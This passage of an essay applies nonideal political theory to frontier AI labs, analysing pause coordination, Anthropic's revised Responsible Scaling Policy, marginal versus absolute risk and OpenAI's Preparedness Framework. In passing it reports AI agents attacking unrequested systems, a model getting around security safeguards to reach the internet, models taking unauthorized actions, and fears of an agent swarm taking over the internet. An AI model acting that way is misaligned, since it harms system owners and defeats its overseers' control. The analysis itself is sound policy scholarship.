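A pause by all the leading companies would avoid most of these drawbacks, but no single company can bring it about. Estlund has a medical example with the same structure. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches up the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Each doctor intends to go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because Patch won't stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, because Slice won't cut. Neither doctor seems to be doing anything wrong, yet the patient dies for no good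 reason.

Estlund calls his solution a plural requirement. It holds for two agents when each would be obliged to do their part if the other did theirs, and when both parts ought to be done. The requirement applies to the combination, not to either agent alone. For two labs, it would mean that Anthropic must pause if OpenAI does, that OpenAI must pause if Anthropic does, and that it ought to be the case that both pause.

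Lawford-Smith would ask who is trying to bring an alternative about. In her view, a crowd of people with no way of making decisions together isn't an agent. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a whole vineyard before the grapes go bad, but a crowd can't be said to have that option if most of its members are unwilling. The leading AI companies are more like the crowd than the union.

How feasible an option is depends on who would carry it out. Suppose there are two labs, that a joint pause is certain to work if both try, and that each independently has a 10% chance of trying. A forecaster would give the pause a 1% chance. The pause is 10% feasible for either lab alone, because we assume that this lab tries and ask how likely the other is to try too. It is 100% feasible for the two labs acting together, because we then assume that both try. Each lab can truthfully say that a joint pause is unlikely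 to work, even though the only obstacle is that one or both of them might not try.

But the formula uses the best action available, which may not be pausing in the hope that the other lab will follow. Suppose one lab publicly offers to pause if the other does, with inspectors to check, and this raises the other's chance of agreeing to 40%. Then the joint pause was 40% feasible for the first lab all along, and the lab had underestimated this by considering only a unilateral pause. The lab also risks fairly little by making the offer, since it doesn't have to stop if the other refuses. Slice, by contrast, can't do part of the operation to find out whether Patch will turn up.

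In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei took a step in this direction by proposing to slow the rate at which models become more capable, without halting training. His first reason was that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

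His plan sorts its three steps by who can take them. The first is admitting embedded evaluators, which one company can do alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever others did. The second, agreeing on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, requires the whole industry in democratic countries. Some of this is "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on states. The first step also makes the second more feasible, because companies are more likely to accept limits if someone can check that their rivals comply.

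Some evidence suggests that the other companies are more willing to cooperate than people assume. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Their responses commit them to nothing, and the proposal was for less than a pause. But a company that still says its rivals would never cooperate now has to explain why it doesn't take them at their word and make a specific offer.

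Amodei also thinks that a pause wouldn't have been worth much in 2023, when people first proposed it. He compares studying the risks of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reasonable answer for alignment research, but a weaker one for security and legislation, which take years to prepare and didn't have to wait for better models.

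### Changing the circumstances

Nate Soares thinks AI companies owe more than good behaviour in a bad situation. In a November 19, 2026 article criticising Amodei's television interview, he described the companies' usual defence as a claim that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He therefore demanded that anyone who builds AI on those grounds do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

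In Lawford-Smith's terms, the train defence treats other people's behaviour as a soft constraint, which is legitimate. But soft constraints can be weakened, so a company that relies on one should be asked what it has done to weaken it. Even if the company can't stop AI development alone, it may still be able to call for a slowdown.

"Everything in your power" is too strong if Soares means it literally. A company has limited money and attention, and if it spent all of both on campaigning, it would soon lose the influence it needs to campaign. A more defensible version is that a company should take the steps that do the most good for the money and attention they use, including steps that will probably fail. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a campaign has a 5% chance of producing laws that would cut it to 6%. The campaign reduces the risk by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points on average,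 which is more than an internal safety measure that is certain to work but reduces the risk by only 0.1 points.

A company can run such a campaign without anyone's cooperation, although it can't make lawmakers agree. People often confuse what a company can ask for with what lawmakers will accept. In another essay, Amodei says that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He writes that these were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". They could always have asked for more, but he doubted that lawmakers would agree, and lawmakers' willingness depends partly on what well-known companies ask for. Modest requests may still have been the best tactic if Anthropic would have lost its credibility by asking for more, but that doesn't show that bigger requests were infeasible.

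Anthropic has since asked for more. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. So Soares can hardly say that the company is doing nothing to change its circumstances. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn didn't contain the pacing ideas. Anthony Cimino explained in October that these ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz objected that offering a bill without them as late as September suggested Anthropic would settle for too little.

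Cimino's explanation is plausible for a bill written within weeks of the September essay. It will become less plausible with each later bill that leaves out pacing, because Anthropic has shown that it can draft legislation. If Anthropic is still circulating bills without binding limits a year from now, the most likely explanation will be that it doesn't want those limits enough or has decided that they can't pass.

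Karpf doubts that Amodei should set the pace at all, since Amodei's company is winning the race and stands to gain from the result. This is a good reason for people outside the companies to write the limits, but not for Anthropic to keep quiet about needing them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. If he is right, a successful campaign could reduce the competitive pressure that companies describe as unavoidable.

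Some of what Soares asks for doesn't depend on lawmakers or rivals. Soares says that when Anderson Cooper asked about extinction in the television interview, Amodei avoided the question by insisting that the concerns of Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, weren't primarily about that company. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei wasn't hiding the danger altogether, since he had written about catastrophic damage in his essay that same month, but he could have answered Cooper directly without waiting for anyone else to act.

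## What a developer should do when its rivals will not cooperate

A company can speak frankly about danger whatever its rivals do, but deciding how much danger to create is harder, because a lab that holds back alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic changed its answer to this problem in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The policy is a useful case of partial compliance because it states both what Anthropic thinks every developer should do and what it will do if the others don't.

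### The rule before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The 2025 edition kept the same logic. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but the stronger safeguards were ready.

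This was a rule about absolute risk. Anthropic now describes it as a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

The old promise was firm by default but had exceptions, which Anthropic could use only after a rival had actually misbehaved. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

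### A plan for one company and a recommendation for all

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It keeps the main change made in February, which Anthropic explains as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

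The policy now has two lists of safeguards for each dangerous capability. One is Anthropic's plan for itself, which it expects to achieve whatever anyone else does. The other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The difference is largest for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself:

| Aim | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
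|---|---|---|
| Security | Complete ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers | Make a strong argument that even state-backed teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model |
| Insiders | Keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats | Make a strong argument that even staff with full access, up to the chief executive, won't get significant help in causing a catastrophe |
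| Alignment | Assess Claude systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | Make a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic's plan mostly lists activities, while the recommendations describe results, so a company could finish every project in the middle column and still be unable to make any of the arguments in the right-hand column. The gap is much smaller for less extreme capabilities. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will.

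Anthropic calls the recommendations the "north star" for its planning and its work on public policy. They are a modest piece of ideal theory because they describe what developers would do if all of them complied, but not who should own a perfect lab or how fast it should grow. They also let each developer find its own way to show that the risk is low, and Anthropic would like third parties to judge the developers' arguments.

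### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy adds commitments that apply only in certain situations. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
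| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
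| Some competitors are careless and Anthropic has no clear lead | No commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the others and is the ordinary case of partial compliance. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026). But critics wanted to know when the company would have to pause, and nobody had suggested that it was forbidden to do so.

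The wording also puts the burden of proof on the case for delay. In the first two situations, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, but companies hide most of what they are building. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and in those cases it has not promised to delay.

### When everyone's marginal risk is zero

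In the ordinary case, a company may want to argue that its marginal risk is small, meaning that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models would pose anyway. The argument's strength depends on whether the dangers from its models overlap with the dangers from the others.

Suppose five companies sell models that could help terrorists make a weapon, and there is a 10% chance of an attack if at least one of the models is available. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 10%, since the terrorists could use another. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together the five create all of the risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

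Now suppose the danger is losing control of a model inside the company that built it, and each of five companies independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. One company adds 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 1.8 percentage points, which is almost all of its 2% absolute risk. So the argument from marginal risk suits misuse much better than accidents in the lab, which are a large part of what worries people about automated AI research.

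It also suits followers better than leaders. A company that releases a model no more dangerous than those already on sale may add very little risk, but the first company to build a more dangerous one adds nearly all of the extra risk, at least until its rivals catch up.

Anthropic's policy limits the use of marginal risk in two ways. First, the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. Second, if it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement is a small version of Nate Soares's demand that companies try to change their circumstances, though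 Anthropic only has to report its efforts.

Second, more people have to approve the decision. Risk Reports normally need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public's interest, must also approve the report. This is better than leaving the decision to the two people who run the process, but the added approval isn't fully independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

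The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but it lets the company lower those requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

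OpenAI's clause closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Both keep a unilateral standard by default and make an exception once a rival has broken it. Since February, Anthropic has had no binding standard by default at the highest levels of capability, though the standard returns under certain conditions. As written, OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter than Anthropic's current policy at those levels until a rival breaks the standard.

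The weakness of a clause like OpenAI's is that the least careful company can set the level for everyone. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, and four companies are at 8 when a fifth releases a dangerous model at 3. Under the clause, each of the four could drop to just above 3. The condition about overall risk wouldn't stop them if their models' dangers overlapped with those of the fifth company's model, because its release would already have created those dangers. Anthropic's extra approvals don't rule out this result, but someone outside management would at least have to agree to it.

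### Weighing risks against benefits

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. In the August 2026 report, it bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if severe misalignment has gone unnoticed. The report also includes an overall assessment, a list of limitations, and Claude's review of the argument.

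An example with invented numbers shows how two of these claims combine. If there is a 2% chance of severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and a 60% chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. Whether 0.8% counts as "low" depends on the stakes, since a failure rate that would be excellent for a new restaurant would be terrible for a dam.

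The risk rating largely determines the rest of the decision. If the risk really is low, modest benefits will outweigh it, and the company doesn't need to mention its rivals. If the risk is high, the company has to defend itself by pointing to large benefits or small marginal risk, and it needs more signatures.

A company that counts only the risk it adds must also count only the benefits it adds. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce welfare by 1,000 units, and a model brings benefits worth 15. If the model's absolute risk is 2%, the expected loss is 20, so releasing it isn't justified. If its marginal risk is only 0.5%, counting that alone lowers the expected loss to 5, and the release seems justified. But if rivals would have supplied most of the same benefits, the model might add only 3 units, and the release is unjustified again. Anthropic's policy calls for the company to include the benefits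 of advancing the frontier when marginal risk is part of the case, but it doesn't specify that the company should count only the benefits it adds.

The policy treats "the world at large" as the beneficiary. That is the right group to consider, but treating it as a single group hides a problem of fairness that a net benefit would not solve. A model's makers and customers gain the most from it, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe.

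### Full responsibility in a non-ideal environment

In January 2026, a month before it changed the policy, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic wrote that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It said that its own efforts are shaped by a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science, but added, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

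A company can take full responsibility for its actions in January and still decline in February to promise to do what it thinks every developer should do, because being answerable for an action doesn't require having promised to do something better. A builder who won't promise to finish a house by June, for example, can still accept the blame for finishing late.

Taking full responsibility is in tension with the argument from marginal risk, which justifies going ahead because the danger would exist anyway. Suppose that several factories poison a river, and that the fish would have died even if any one of the factories had been clean. An owner who takes full responsibility for their own pollution can't say that it made no difference. They can say that they had a good reason to keep the factory open, and accept blame if the reason turns out to be bad. For Anthropic, taking full responsibility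 would mean answering for the absolute risk of its models and using its rivals' conduct only to explain why it went ahead. The duty to report absolute risk fits well with this.

For ordinary harms, taking responsibility can partly mean accepting legal liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he supports making AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and rejects the idea that obeying AI legislation should protect them. Liability means much less for a catastrophe, since no company could compensate the victims and there might be nobody left to sue. A company has to take responsibility for that kind of harm beforehand, for example by publishing evidence and letting outsiders block a decision. And since "cannot commit" mostly means that committing would require giving up too much, a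 company that takes full responsibility also has to defend its judgment of what is too much.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

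Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress multiplies, the effect is large. In the policy's example, the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, and doubling the rate makes it grow 81-fold (9²). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private August report, which in the same example would mean about 76-fold growth (9¹·⁹⁷). METR still reported that most of the researchers involved, its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by mid-July.

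On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and the pace of its research, not on the performance of its current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

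Using expectations is sensible, because a rule that waited for proof would probably take effect too late. In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The drawback is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for those models.

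Under the old approach, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards ready when it reached a threshold, or pause. The current policy requires it to carry out the projects in its own plan and report on their progress, with at least one outside expert reviewing the reports. The company had already finished one of these projects, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as October 6, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such workarounds.

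Reaching the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic might have had to if it was about to build a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. Such evidence is hard to find when, as Amodei wrote in November, the American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down anyway. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. If a leading company is three months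 ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead.

The delay shows that a developer may still do something it has declined to promise. But without a promise, nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay before it happened, and nobody can count on another one.

### Rawls's three tests

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls wrote that nonideal theory looks for courses of action that are "morally permissible and politically possible as well as likely to be effective". He was writing about relations between states, but these three tests are general enough to apply to a company's policy.

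Permissibility comes first in Rawls's list, and it limits what the other two can justify. In war, he held, a decent state must respect the human rights of enemy civilians even if the enemy does not respect anyone's. He allowed one exception, for a supreme emergency, which he thought might have justified Britain's bombing of German cities while the country stood alone against the Nazis, but not later in the war. Anthropic's original policy had the same structure, with a strict rule and an exception for an extreme emergency. The present policy treats ordinary competition as reason enough not to be bound. Rawls would have wanted a stronger reason for setting aside a rule meant to protect bystanders from being killed, as a limit on catastrophic risk is.

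A defender could reply that Anthropic isn't trying to harm anyone, and that bystanders are safer if it stays in the race. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take it. Many people think that George may take the job, though Williams used the case to criticize the assumption that he must. But taking it reduces the danger only because George would work more slowly than the other candidate. The argument would be much weaker if he intended to run the world's most productive weapons laboratory, and Amodei accepts that leading the AI field speeds up its development.

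RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and only about 60% when somebody else does. The argument is correct but incomplete. On those figures, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, because its participation lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. Its absolute risk is still 20%, which is indefensible by the standard of any other industry. Taking part is therefore better than standing aside, but the figures give an even stronger reason to slow everybody down.

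The present policy does well on political possibility because Anthropic is already carrying it out. The old one is harder to judge because the company dropped it before having to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its position. There is some evidence that at least modest restraint is possible. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training around then, though neither company stopped altogether. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a longer delay, of six weeks, in November, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, though they may have been reacting to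 something else and might feel differently about a year's delay.

The law is also less of an obstacle to acting alone than to acting together. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, American competition law targets agreements, so a company that pauses on its own raises little concern. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. This is awkward for Anthropic's reasoning, because pausing alone is the option it can most easily take but considers least useful.

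### Is the policy likely to be effective?

Holden Karnofsky's defence of the new policy is mainly about this test. He prefers goals the company can achieve, and he doesn't think the policy needs unbreakable promises to work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that he had hoped voluntary practices would feed into law. If many developers use a safeguard, or agree that it matters, governments can require it more easily. Company practices would become a floor for regulation if political will were strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it were weak, and neither outcome requires a company to have promised to stop.

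Early results give this some support. Anthropic has met several of its published goals, including the one on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which it was only moderately confident of achieving. In April it reported that it had launched its ambitious security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. People may well get more done under a deadline they can meet than under one they expect to miss. Still, a company that chooses its own goals and marks its own progress can always do well by choosing easy goals, and launching a security project is easier than making a model hard to steal.

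Evidence also supports the hope about regulation. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act built on frameworks like Anthropic's. But a law based on Anthropic's plan would require companies to run research projects and keep logs, while a law based on its recommendations would require them to show that their models are safe. Anthropic wants the second kind of rule for everyone, but lawmakers who hear that the most safety-minded company can't commit to it may doubt that they can require it of the others.

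The Center for AI Safety describes the larger danger as a vicious circle, in which each company's racing becomes the next company's reason to race. A small model shows when this happens. Take RogerDearnaley's figures, and add two more assumptions. If a lab and its rival both slow down, the chance of a good outcome is 90%. If both race, either may get there first, so it is 70%, halfway between 80% and 60%. The lab sees its choices like this:

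| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 90% | 60% |
| Lab races | 80% | 70% |

Let r be the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow down. Slowing down gives 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.3r, and racing gives 0.8r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 + 0.1r. Slowing down is better if r is above 0.5. If the rival sees things the same way, two outcomes are stable. Both labs may slow down because each expects the other to, or both may race because each expects the other to race, even though both think racing is the worse outcome.

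In this model, a lab raises its rivals' estimates of r when it publicly promises to stop at a certain level of danger, and lowers them when it withdraws the promise. Anthropic's argument about collective action omits this effect. If a rival's estimate falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the rival will switch to racing, and the lab can then cite that racing to justify having withdrawn. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's old pledge was influencing anyone in this way. OpenAI and Google may have ignored it, or assumed, correctly, that Anthropic would drop it when it became hard to keep.

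Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the race to the top. By leading, Anthropic encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safeguards, and he doesn't think that is worthwhile if the industry's best safeguards are still far from adequate. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* says that Anthropic's call for a pause reads like lip service when the company also says it can't pause alone. The November delay partly answers this complaint, if it was real. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replies that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators working inside the company could settle the question more reliably if they can see its training schedule and are free to publish what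 they find.

The commitments that depend on competitors are the most promising part of the policy, because they could raise everyone's estimate of r without requiring Anthropic to stop alone. But they currently require too much evidence to have much effect. In the model, a lab should slow down once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, while Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of three rivals has an 80% chance of slowing down, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three will is only 0.8³ ≈ 51%. That is just enough in the model to make slowing down the better choice, but it falls well short of strong evidence. If the policy required less evidence, Anthropic would sometimes slow down when a competitor didn't, but in November it accepted a six-week delay without asking for any evidence about its competitors.

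## What a long-range ideal still contributes

When Anthropic put off its next training run for six weeks, people didn't need a picture of the perfect lab to see that this was safer than continuing. But comparing options two at a time can go wrong if the better one today rules out a much better one later. For example, a company might back a national law that makes AI models somewhat safer but also stops states from passing stricter rules. The best argument for keeping a long-range ideal, a picture of where AI development ought to end up, is that it can help reformers recognize steps like this before they take them.

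### A step up that blocks the way

Sen had pointed out that we can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley without knowing about Everest. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons replies that a climber who wants to reach the highest peak needs to know which one it is, because the easiest way up may end on top of a foothill. Simmons therefore judges a reform by whether it is a morally permissible part of a feasible programme for reaching full justice. A reform can fail this test even if it improves matters now, because it blocks the way to full justice, and can pass even if it makes matters worse for a while.

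Rawls requires that a course of action be likely to be effective, and Simmons reads this requirement strictly. Holden Karnofsky would count Anthropic's safety policy as effective if it reduces risk at the margin and helps shape law. Simmons would also ask whether the policy makes a fully safe way of developing AI easier or harder to reach.

One reform can make another harder to achieve, even when the two would work well together. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, gives immigration as an example. Even if more open borders and a more generous welfare state would be good together, some people worry that opening the borders first would make voters less willing to pay for welfare. Someone who judged each reform separately might approve of both and not notice that the order matters.

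Robeyns makes the same point with numbers. On a scale where full justice is 100, a society starts at 50 and can move to B, at 70, or to S, at 55. B looks better, but it can lead no higher than C, at 80, while S can lead to T, at 95. A reformer who compares only B with S will choose B and end up at 80 instead of 95. Robeyns concludes that reformers need a complete "navigation map" with their ultimate goal marked on it.

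The map matters more than the goal in this example. The society never reaches 100, and S is the better choice because T scores 95 and C only 80. A reformer could make that choice by comparing whole paths instead of single steps, without knowing what a score of 100 would involve. Sen could accept this, since the reformer is still comparing feasible alternatives, though people would have to look much further ahead than in most of Sen's examples.

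Comparing paths also shows how much people lose through the sacrifice. Suppose each stage lasts ten years. The path through B gives 70 and then 80, while the path through S gives 55 and then 95, so both add up to 150 after twenty years. The path through S is ahead only after that, and anyone who dies in the first decade is worse off for it. Robeyns recognises this problem, and includes sacrificing one generation for later ones among the questions a theory of reform has to consider. The sacrifice is also a gamble if reaching T isn't certain. Let q be the chance of reaching it, and suppose a society that fails stays at 55. The average final score is then 55 + 40q, which is above 80 only if q is more than 62.5%.

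Pablo Gilabert sees no need to choose between ideals and comparisons. In *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory* (2012), he argues that Sen's contrast between them is unconvincing, and that philosophers should keep developing ambitious theories, including theories of perfect justice, while considering carefully whether anyone could put them into practice. This fits his work with Lawford-Smith, which treats politics and culture as soft constraints. People can sometimes loosen such constraints, but they have little reason to try unless someone has described what that would make possible and argued that it would be better.

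### Two peaks and a trough

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus turned the mountains into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Similar arrangements are next to each other, and the height of each one is how just it is. Suppose seven neighbouring arrangements have these scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
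| Where a stepwise improver ends up | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A stepwise improver compares only the neighbouring arrangements and moves to the better one if it beats the current one. Starting from the second position, the improver moves from 5 to 6 and then stops, because the neighbours score 5 and 4. The best arrangement is on the far side of a trough of lower scores. Oddly, a society that starts at the bottom of the trough, with a score of 2, ends up better off than one that starts at 5.

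A society at 6 could try to cross the trough. If p is the chance of getting across and a failed crossing ends at 2, the attempt is worth 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p on average. That is more than 6 only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Even a successful crossing takes time to make up for the losses along the way. If each stage lasts a year, the society spends a year at 4, a year at 2 and a year at 7 before it reaches 9. It takes until the end of the fifth year for its total to exceed what it would have had by staying at 6.

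Troughs exist because the parts of an arrangement affect one another. Gaus took the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used it to study how genes jointly determine an organism's fitness. In Kauffman's model, each of N parts interacts with K others. If K is 0, each part contributes the same amount whatever the others are doing, so improving them one at a time always leads to the best arrangement. If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, and a single change can move the total to almost any value. Safety practices interact too, so a lab that shares its models with outside researchers before the researchers can guard them may get worse before it gets better.

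In a later article, Gaus (2018) gives a political example. A society can leave each of public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs to markets, bureaucrats or democratic votes, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. At present, bureaucrats handle public goods and markets do everything else, for a score of 50. The ideal, at 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the rest to a vote. Putting only public goods to a vote would make the society more like the ideal, but the wealthy might then control the result, and the score would fall to 40. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would raise the score to 60 but make the society less like the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that people who pursue an ideal with many interacting parts are almost certain to face it.

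Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, used computer simulations to compare two ways of searching thousands of landscapes, each with 33 by 33 squares and up to 19 peaks. Problem-solvers moved to the best neighbouring square and stopped when none was better than their own. Ideal-seekers moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to the ideal. The ideal-seekers always reached the ideal, though about 17% of their steps led downhill. Only 35% of the problem-solvers reached it, and the average problem-solver finished at 73% of the ideal's value.

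The gap narrowed when Hankins and colleagues made some arrangements impossible by removing between 3% and 39% of the squares. Ideal-seekers then reached the ideal 67% of the time, compared with 31% for problem-solvers. The ideal-seekers who failed finished at about 37% of the ideal's value on average, against 56% for the problem-solvers who failed. About 6% of all ideal-seekers finished lower than they had started, which can't happen to a problem-solver. Hankins and colleagues don't think this settles the debate, and they note that they gave the ideal-seekers an advantage by always letting them know exactly where the ideal was.

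### How far anyone can see

Gaus's main objection to pursuing ideals is that real reformers have reliable knowledge only of social arrangements close to their own. We can make a reasonable guess about what would happen if voters took over one decision from bureaucrats. We know much less about a society in which several institutions have changed at once, because each change alters the effects of the others. Gaus therefore thinks that a society approaching its ideal would almost certainly have to re-evaluate that ideal drastically.

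In the example with seven arrangements, suppose nobody can tell whether the far side of the trough rises to 9 or only to 5, and both are equally likely. A successful crossing is then worth 7 on average, so trying is better than staying at 6 only if p is above 4/5. If the chance that the far side rises to 9 is below one in four, the crossing isn't worth trying even if it is certain to succeed.

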